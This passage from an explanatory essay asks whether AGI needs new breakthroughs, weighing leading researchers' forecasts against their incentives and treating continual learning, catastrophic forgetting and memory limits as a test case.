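By their estimates, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency corresponds to about 0.065 points on the ECI, and algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. The threshold is therefore a 15% increase in research productivity per ECI point. At that rate, 0.065 points would raise productivity by about 1%, just enough to produce the next 1% gain in efficiency.

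To estimate the current value, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was close to zero. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, productivity rose about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably even lower. They also expect the value to rise, and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

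An average gain in productivity may be a poor guide to progress on conceptual breakthroughs. According to the paper, AI will probably help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, than with work that takes many, such as designing a new architecture. Progress could then speed up briefly and stall until someone improved the parts that AI couldn't help with.

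The same limit applies to the rate of breakthroughs. If AI makes 60% of the work behind a breakthrough four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 55% as long. Breakthroughs then come 1.8 times as often instead of four times, and the chance of finding two in five years rises from 36% to 66%.

Research judgement may be the part that AI doesn't speed up, but AI shows signs of progress there too. The paper cites a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing well between existing options is different from thinking of a new one, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be less useful for breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new environments, but allow that an agent built for narrow optimisation could discover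 one, such as an algorithm that lets a model update its parameters during use.

Discovery could also slow down, because power and capital are limited and some of the evidence on research compute suggests that new ideas need ever larger experiments. At half the original rate, the chance of two ideas in five years falls to 13%.

### What leading researchers expect

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Big Technology in January 2026 that known techniques had plenty of room for improvement, but that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates were continual learning, better memory and more efficient use of context (the text a model can take into account at once). In another interview, he gave even odds that transformers alone would be enough.

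In January 2025, Hassabis's list of what AGI still needed included reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* reports that he later named continual learning and world models, which are internal models of how an environment works and how it will change. Reasoning was no longer on the list after a year of rapid progress with reasoning models. His company develops both large language models and world models, so it could profit whichever turns out to matter more.

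Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the gap is more basic. In a November 2025 interview (Patel, 2025), he argued that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but has a worse career than a student who became good at it after 100 hours. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said AI is now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as people.

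Sutskever has an obvious interest in this view. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, a lot for a research group but far less than the largest AI companies spend, so it can compete only if ideas still matter a great deal. In the same interview, he told Patel that its AI would keep learning from deployment, so the company's plan also depends on progress in continual learning.

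At the other end, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long held what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that clever techniques matter much less than compute, the amount and quality of data, training time and an objective that can scale. In a February 2026 interview, also with Patel, he gave about a 90% chance that AI would equal "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He thought that continual learning might not be necessary, and that developers would probably solve it within a year or two if it was. Anthropic sells large language models and raises money to train bigger ones, and raising that money would be much harder if investors thought the main idea was still missing.

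Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, expects language models to be a dead end on the way to human-level AI. One of his arguments compares a child with a language model. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes, that comes to

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

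which is about as much data as all the text that goes into a large language model. LeCun concludes that text is too poor a source, and that AI must learn by predicting what will happen in the physical world. But people who are blind from birth get almost none of these bytes and are just as intelligent, so the argument shows at most that text alone may be inefficient. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, and he has raised about $1 billion for it.

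Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He was running an education company at the time, so he had less at stake than most of the others. He listed several things that AI agents lacked, including continual learning and the ability to use a computer well, and he considered them difficult but solvable. This view is closer to expecting many small innovations than a few breakthroughs. In a small experiment on the question in 2022, he used modern methods to retrain LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. This cut the network's errors by about 60% with the same data, but larger gains also required more data and compute.

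Marcus still argues that neural networks fail when a problem differs too much from their training data, and that AI needs explicit symbols and world models. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counts some recent successes in his favour because leading models do better when they can write and run code, which is symbolic. He is right that these systems include symbolic tools, but this also weakens his case for a missing breakthrough, because developers added the tools without having to invent much. Marcus has started AI companies, and his reputation rests on decades of criticising deep learning.

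Researchers outside the large companies mostly doubt that scale is enough. In a survey for a 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, who generally can't afford large training runs and have reason to hope that ideas matter. Someone who thinks one modest addition is missing could also give the same answer as someone who thinks ten new paradigms are needed, and it isn't clear whether reasoning training counted as a "current approach" when they answered.

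Almost everyone here makes the forecast that suits their employer, funding or past statements. They may still be right, but their reasons matter more than how many of them hold each view. Despite their disagreements, Hassabis, Sutskever and Karpathy all mention the same gap, which is also the only item on Russell's list that AI clearly hasn't achieved.

### Continual learning as a test case

People keep learning as they work. A language model learns during training, and its parameters then normally stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. It can use whatever is in its context during a task, but once the context is gone, nothing from it carries over unless some software has saved a note. A new employee may be slow in the first week and very useful after six months, while a model with fixed parameters will have the same skills after six months, although it may have better notes.

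Simply continuing to train the model creates a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with two parameters shows why:

$$\text{output} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose the network has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. It then has to learn to answer 3 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Only $w_1$ affects this answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The new answer is right, but the network now answers 4 when both inputs are 1. It could have given both right answers with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, but it lost the first because it learned them one after the other.

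Alternating between the lessons would eventually find those values. Developers can do the same with a large model by mixing old examples into the new training, but this takes more compute, and someone has to choose the examples. If every customer's model learns different things, the company must also store and run many versions. It can't rely on a single safety test of a model either, because the model keeps changing.

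#### The case for more context and memory

Amodei's position is plausible because models already learn a good deal within their context. A model that reads a company's entire code base before it starts may have less need for months of experience. Notes and summaries can carry information from one session to the next. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, for example, a harness with better memory brought GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score without any new way of learning.

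A job lasts much longer than a game. An employee who reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day would get through 7.5 million in a year of 250 working days. In an ordinary transformer every token attends to all the earlier ones, so a context of that length takes about 56 times as many comparisons as one of a million tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B also stores about 330 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, which would come to 2.5 terabytes for the year. Engineers have many ways to reduce both the computation and the storage. Hassabis suggests that a model should store only what is important, but people learn partly on the job how to judge what will turn out to be important.

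Frequent retraining could be another substitute. In 2025 the software company Cursor described updating its code-completion model several times a day, using reinforcement learning on whether programmers accepted the model's suggestions. The task is narrow, feedback is instant, and every user gets the same updated model. Still, the example shows that known methods can make a deployed model learn from its work within hours.

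#### The case for a new method

Patel has argued that notes can't replace practice. In a June 2025 essay, he imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom tries to play once and then leaves written instructions for the next. However good the instructions become, he argues, the next student won't be able to play. The example is unfair to language models in one respect, because each new copy starts with great skill in many subjects, but it does illustrate the difference between knowing how something should be done and being able to do it.

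If a skill has to be in the parameters, the model must also choose what to learn, and do so from few examples. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by researchers at MIT, tried this with existing methods. A model read a passage, wrote its own training material about it and then trained on that material. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for material that helped. Its accuracy in answering questions about the passages without seeing them rose from about 33% to 47%. This was a partial solution without a breakthrough, but the model got worse at earlier passages as it learned new ones, which is the old problem of forgetting.

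Sutskever's argument implies that better updating wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model that needs far more examples than a person to learn anything would gain little from one day's work, even if it updated its parameters every evening. Byrnes goes further and expects the solution to come from a different, brain-like algorithm.

A long trial could separate these possibilities better than another exam. Researchers could have the same model do a job for 100 days, once with all its notes and once with its memory wiped every night, and compare it with people new to the job. If the model with notes keeps improving at a human pace, and improves more when it has more room for them, then it lacked memory, which further engineering can supply. If it stops improving after the first few days no matter how much it can store, while the people keep getting better, a new method looks much more necessary.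 The trial would have to use one fixed version of the model. Companies now replace their models every few months, so when results improve, customers can't easily tell whether the system has learned the job or its developer has trained a better one.
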